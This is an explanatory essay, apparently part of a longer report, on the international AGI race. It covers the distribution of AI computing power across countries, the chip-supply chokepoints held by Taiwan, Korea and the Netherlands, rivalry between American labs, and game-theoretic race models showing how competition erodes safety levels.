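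Customs forms seldom name the chip inside a server, and chips can cross several borders. Juniewicz found a mismatch between Chinese and Malaysian records. With mismatches like this, a researcher can count the same servers as Malaysian or Chinese, depending on which country's records they trust.

何 reports that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but 10% of the computing power, so the average AI chip in China is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. The American share of computing power is also growing. The United States accounted for 78% of the computing power added in the first half of 2026, and IANS's *US to have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028* (2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expects the country to have 80% of the world's computing power by 2028.

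By these figures, the rest of the world hosts nearly twice as much AI computing power as China. But a country that hosts chips may have no control over them. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) separates what a country's companies supply from what happens on its territory. Of the 137 inputs to AI that it tracks, Swiss companies supply nine, but the work for only one takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies supply one, while the work for four takes place in Vietnam. According to the report, neither kind of link proves that the country's government is in control.

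American companies own most of the world's AI chips, wherever the chips are. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But Epoch AI also notes that most frontier developers rent their chips, so ownership doesn't show who uses them. Chinese companies rent some of the chips in third countries. ChinaTalk estimated that they rent about one million chips abroad. If the world total at the end of 2025 was 20 million H100-equivalents, as ChinaTalk assumed, the 18% that seems to belong to neither side comes to 3.6 million. Even if some of the rented chips are in the United States, Chinese developers may be using around a quarter of that 18%.

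### Seven possible contenders

A government that wants AI chips in its country can do a lot to attract them. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, uses a financial model to rank countries as places to build data centres. The United States and the United Arab Emirates come first because large projects open soonest there. India is fifth, behind Finland and Canada, and Germany is last. Chips cost about the same everywhere and make up most of the bill, so speed matters more than cheap power or low taxes. A one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million over its life.

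This ranking could change quickly. A one-year delay would put the United States fifth, and India would rise to second if it opened its sites a year sooner. A war that delayed the UAE's projects by a year and a half would drop it to fourth. This is a real risk. Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 about the war in Iran and how a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

Building a frontier developer is much harder than hosting a data centre. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's newsletter that draws on Epoch AI's data, reports that American developers released 104 notable language models in 2025 and Chinese developers released 62. South Korea came third with nine, followed by Europe excluding Britain with six and Britain with two. These counts don't measure quality, and one excellent model could make up for many mediocre ones. But no country outside the United States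 has had the top model on Epoch AI's capabilities index since 2023.

| Country | AI computing power at home | A well-known developer | Dependence on American suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Level with the US for speed of building | Technology Innovation Institute | Nvidia chips, with a US licence |
| Saudi Arabia | Large plans that depend on imported chips | Humain | Nvidia chips, with a US licence |
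| France | A gigawatt-scale site planned | Mistral | Nvidia chips |
| Britain | A marginal share of AI supercomputers | Google DeepMind | Nvidia and Google chips, and an American owner |
| South Korea | No major AI cluster known to be running in June 2026 | LG | Nvidia chips, which use Korean memory |
| Japan | A marginal share of AI supercomputers | Sakana AI | Nvidia chips |
| India | Fifth in the Carnegie ranking of places to build | Sarvam AI | Nvidia chips |

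The entries for Britain and Japan come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which found that both countries and Germany were once supercomputing powers. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy write that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined seem to have less computing power than Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. They expect the planned French site to match, at best, what the leaders built years earlier.

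Britain is the strongest of the seven on talent, because many of the people who build Google's Gemini models work in London. But Google has owned DeepMind since 2014, and most of Google's data centres are outside Britain. If the British government took over DeepMind's London offices, it would get some excellent researchers but few of the chips they use.

All seven countries also depend on the U.S. government to let them buy chips. The United States extended its chip controls to the UAE and Saudi Arabia in 2023, according to ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, India's and both Gulf states' AI plans depended on getting more chips when the Biden administration proposed its worldwide licensing system. The Trump administration dropped that system, but its November 2026 rule showed that Washington can quickly tighten access for other countries. The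 main alternative supplier, Huawei, can't make enough chips even for China.

Any country with enough chips can download an open model that is about four months behind the best closed ones and run it without having its own AI developer. Aschenbrenner's safety argument implies that a rival less than six months behind is close enough to rule out a pause. By that threshold, the UAE could be a near-peer in the models it uses without building any of them. It would still depend on whoever releases the next model. That could change if someone releases an open model that can do AI research, because a country with many chips could then use it to improve AI without many researchers. Aschenbrenner didn't consider this path because he expected open models to fall far behind.

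### Countries that can block supply

Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands can slow down both the United States and China without building a frontier model. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* tracks the three scarcest parts of an AI chip. Taiwan's TSMC supplies two of them, the most advanced wafers and the packaging, and the third, high-bandwidth memory, comes mainly from South Korea. TSMC needs EUV lithography machines from ASML in the Netherlands.

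These suppliers have more influence when chips are scarce. CNAS (2026) judged that chip production had come to limit how fast anyone could add computing power, since new factories take years to build. Li (2026), in *Weekly news roundup*, reported in July that demand was outpacing the supply of wafers, memory and packaging. Aschenbrenner had not expected chips to be the limit, but in 2026 they were holding back the American side as well as the Chinese.

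Aschenbrenner recognized how much depends on Taiwan. He compared its position to Berlin's if most of the uranium in 1960 had been there, and noted that he expected AGI in 2027, a common guess for when China would be ready to invade. But he treated Taiwan as a place to fight over rather than as a government with choices. Epoch AI estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to a chip supply shock as America's, which gives Beijing a reason to hesitate before invading.

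The power to stop others from building AGI does not bring a supplier any closer to building it. None of the supplier countries can act alone for long, because each needs parts or customers from the others. So far they have used their position mostly to help the United States. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell EUV machines to China, and US rules bar TSMC from making AI chips for Huawei.

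Many governments also seem to overlook their own strengths. Liu and Turobov checked 117 policy documents against their list of inputs to AI and found that a third of the inputs never come up. A third of all references concern just four items: public subsidies, standards bodies, rules on where data may be stored, and national datasets.

Countries that host data centres have a different kind of influence. According to CSIS, Malaysia was on course to have the world's third-largest data-centre industry by 2026, and chips there have reached Chinese developers through rental and smuggling. A host could also seize a cluster, but newer ones would soon overtake it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the performance of the leading systems was doubling every nine months. At that rate, a host that seized the world's largest cluster and couldn't add to it would have half as much computing power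 as the new leader after nine months and a quarter after 18. The seizure would matter little over a decade of ordinary progress, but a great deal if an intelligence explosion took less than a year.

### Rivals in the same country

A leading American lab faces a greater short-term threat from another American lab than from a Chinese one. In CAISI's tests on private software tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored far closer to Anthropic's Mythos Preview than DeepSeek's V4 Pro did to either. Anthropic and OpenAI also compete for the same customers and researchers.

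Aschenbrenner used the rivalry between American labs in two arguments. To show how fast China could catch up, he pointed to Google's pursuit of OpenAI. He also described the labs' poor security as a tragedy of the commons, because precautions that slow a lab by 10% hurt it against its American competitors, though the country would be better off if every lab accepted them. By his reasoning, then, competition between American companies was helping China steal from all of them. He left this competition out of his account of the race partly because he expected Washington to bring the leading labs into a single government project, which would have made the United States one player, but that hadn't happened by December 2026.

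Other writers on the AGI race also switch between discussing countries and companies. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) treats the race mainly as a contest between the United States and China. But one contributor, Miles Brundage, thinks fierce competition makes both companies and countries cut corners on safety, and says this is already visible in the commercial sector. Two other contributors, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies to set common standards. They argue that companies would join because members could sell to governments and outsiders could lose access to valuable markets.

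### A race between any number of teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how the number of contenders affects the danger. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

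Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks another team's success is as bad as a disaster. A high μ means skill matters more than taking risks.

The simplest case is one where nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), or *se*. The gain is therefore ε*se*/μ. But the team would have won anyway in 1/*n* of cases, and there the extra danger costs it ε/*n*. No team wants to change its choice once the gain equals the cost, which happens at

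s = μ ÷ (e × n)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. When μ and *e* are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when enmity is 0.5:

| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 5 | Five teams, μ = 5 |
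|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually make a disaster more likely. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and with five teams the winner is less likely to be weak. Disaster also generally becomes more likely when teams know more about one another, because teams that know they are close take more risks.

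### When the teams are companies

The last row of the table is probably the closest to reality, since labs publish their benchmark results, though they keep some models to themselves. In that case the leader's safety depends only on its lead over the second team, Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to *s* − Δ. Winning is then worth *s* − Δ to the second team, and letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). These are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, so that is the most safety the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to undercut it.

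This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's argument that a long lead over China would leave time for safety. Suppose the best American lab is 0.5 ahead of the best Chinese one but only 0.1 ahead of the next American one, and every team has an enmity of 1. The leader could choose a safety level of 0.5 if China were its only rival, but the second American lab limits it to 0.1, and a longer lead over China would not raise that limit.

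The outcome is better if American labs mind losing to each other less than they mind losing to China. The original model gives all teams the same enmity, but the calculation also works if enmity varies. If the American rival's enmity is 0.2, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.1 ÷ 0.2, or 0.5, the same as against China alone. When nobody knows anyone's capability, five companies with an enmity of 0.4 are as dangerous as two countries with an enmity of 1. So the number of companies matters less than how much each of them minds losing. The labs' willingness to skimp on security, which Aschenbrenner complained about, suggests that they mind quite a lot.

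The model also supports leaving out small countries. It draws every team's capability from the same range, but a country with 1% of the world's chips would nearly always have low capability and would hardly affect the leader's choice.

Later models treat the teams as companies from the start. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) reuses the model above, defining enmity as how much a firm minds losing to another firm. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes three labs moving from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses human scientists. Each lab gets the whole benefit of arriving earlier but bears only part of the added risk. In the main example, racing labs get there in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a shared rule limits how much computing power they put into research, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about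 4%. The 75% is an assumption taken from a scenario, so the difference between the two cases matters more than the exact figures. Gan also finds that one lab slowing down alone achieves much less than a rule for all of them, because its rivals slow down only partway.

Some theorists are less pessimistic. In *AI races*, an unpublished reply to this kind of model, Ord argues that companies are unlikely to end up with very low safety because they all have better options, such as drawing lots to decide who drops out or agreeing to publish their safety research. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds that at intermediate levels of danger, the same two firms could settle into either racing or pacing. When pacing, the leader stops a certain distance beyond what is known to be safe and waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. The outcome depends partly on what each firm expects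 of the other, so a race is more likely when a firm expects one.

### The case for counting two countries

Among countries, treating the race as one between the United States and China is still a reasonable simplification. To match China's 10% of the world's AI computing power, a third country would have to host more than half of the computing power outside those two, and there is no sign that any does. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026) similarly reports that people in nearly 150 countries use AI, but the United States and China control most of the infrastructure.

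Computing power separates the United States from everyone else much more clearly than it separates China from the rest. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that only three of the about 60 largest AI data centres, running or under construction, are in China. China stands out because it has several developers within months of the frontier and its own chip industry, though a limited one. A third country could buy more chips in a few years if Washington allowed it, but it would have no obvious way to buy the equivalent of DeepSeek and Moonshot. Of the three criteria in *America's Superintelligence Project*, talent therefore best explains why Europe and the Gulf are not contenders, while a lack of chips better explains why Russia and North Korea are not.

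Countries are also the right unit for anyone who wants to slow the race. Congress could limit all the American labs with one law, and Beijing could do the same for the Chinese ones, so the two governments together have authority over almost every serious contender. Gan's model suggests that a rule has to bind every lab to slow the race. Washington hasn't tried such a rule. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI.
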